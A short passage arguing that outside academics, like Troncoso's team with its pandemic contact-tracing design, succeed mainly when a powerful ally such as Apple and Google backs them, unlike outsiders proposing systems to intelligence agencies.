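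The pandemic provides some evidence that outsiders can do better when they offer a design. Troncoso and her colleagues, mostly academics, were able to publish theirs within months of the outbreak because cryptographers had spent decades developing its methods. But the design prevailed in much of the world largely because Apple and Google controlled the phones and preferred something similar. Outsiders proposing a better system to an intelligence agency would have no such ally.
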